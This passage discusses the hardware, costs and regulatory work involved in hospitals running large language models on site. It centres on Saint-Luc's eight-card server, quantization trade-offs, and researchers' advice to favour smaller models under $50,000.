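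The assistant needs only a small part of this server. The eight cards have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, 141 each, and Qwen3-235B takes up 235 at the hospital's setting of 8 bits per parameter. The server can handle about two requests per second, but users sent an average of only 127 messages a day. Two cards could hold the model at 8 bits, and one could hold it at 4 bits with 23 gigabytes left for patient records. A hospital might therefore run the same model for much less than $400,000, provided it first tests whether rounding to 4 bits harms the answers.

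Saving money is harder with the largest models. Dell's page for Qwen's 397B model lists only a server with H200 cards as compatible. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as impractical for clinics with little computing power and prohibitively expensive to fine-tune. Even Saint-Luc intends to use its server to fine-tune small and medium-sized models. A hospital that wants to train a model on its own notes will therefore probably choose a smaller one, even if it uses a larger one for general questions.

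A large university hospital or a hospital group can justify such a server if it has staff to run the server and several departments share it. Xu and colleagues state that most healthcare institutions can't host models above 70B. For these institutions, Griot and colleagues recommend smaller models on hardware costing less than $50,000, and consider these models comparable to larger ones for many retrieval and summarising tasks. One 40-gigabyte card running a 27B model falls in this price range. If each of Saint-Luc's 127 daily messages took as long as one of Gemma's summaries, the card would be in use for about 47 minutes a day, though users would have to queue at busy times.

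A small clinic may not be able to afford even that hardware, and buying it is only part of the work. Before using the assistant, Saint-Luc assessed the risks to data protection, trained its users and notified the Belgian medicines agency that it was running an in-house medical device. A smaller model used for the same purpose would need much the same work.
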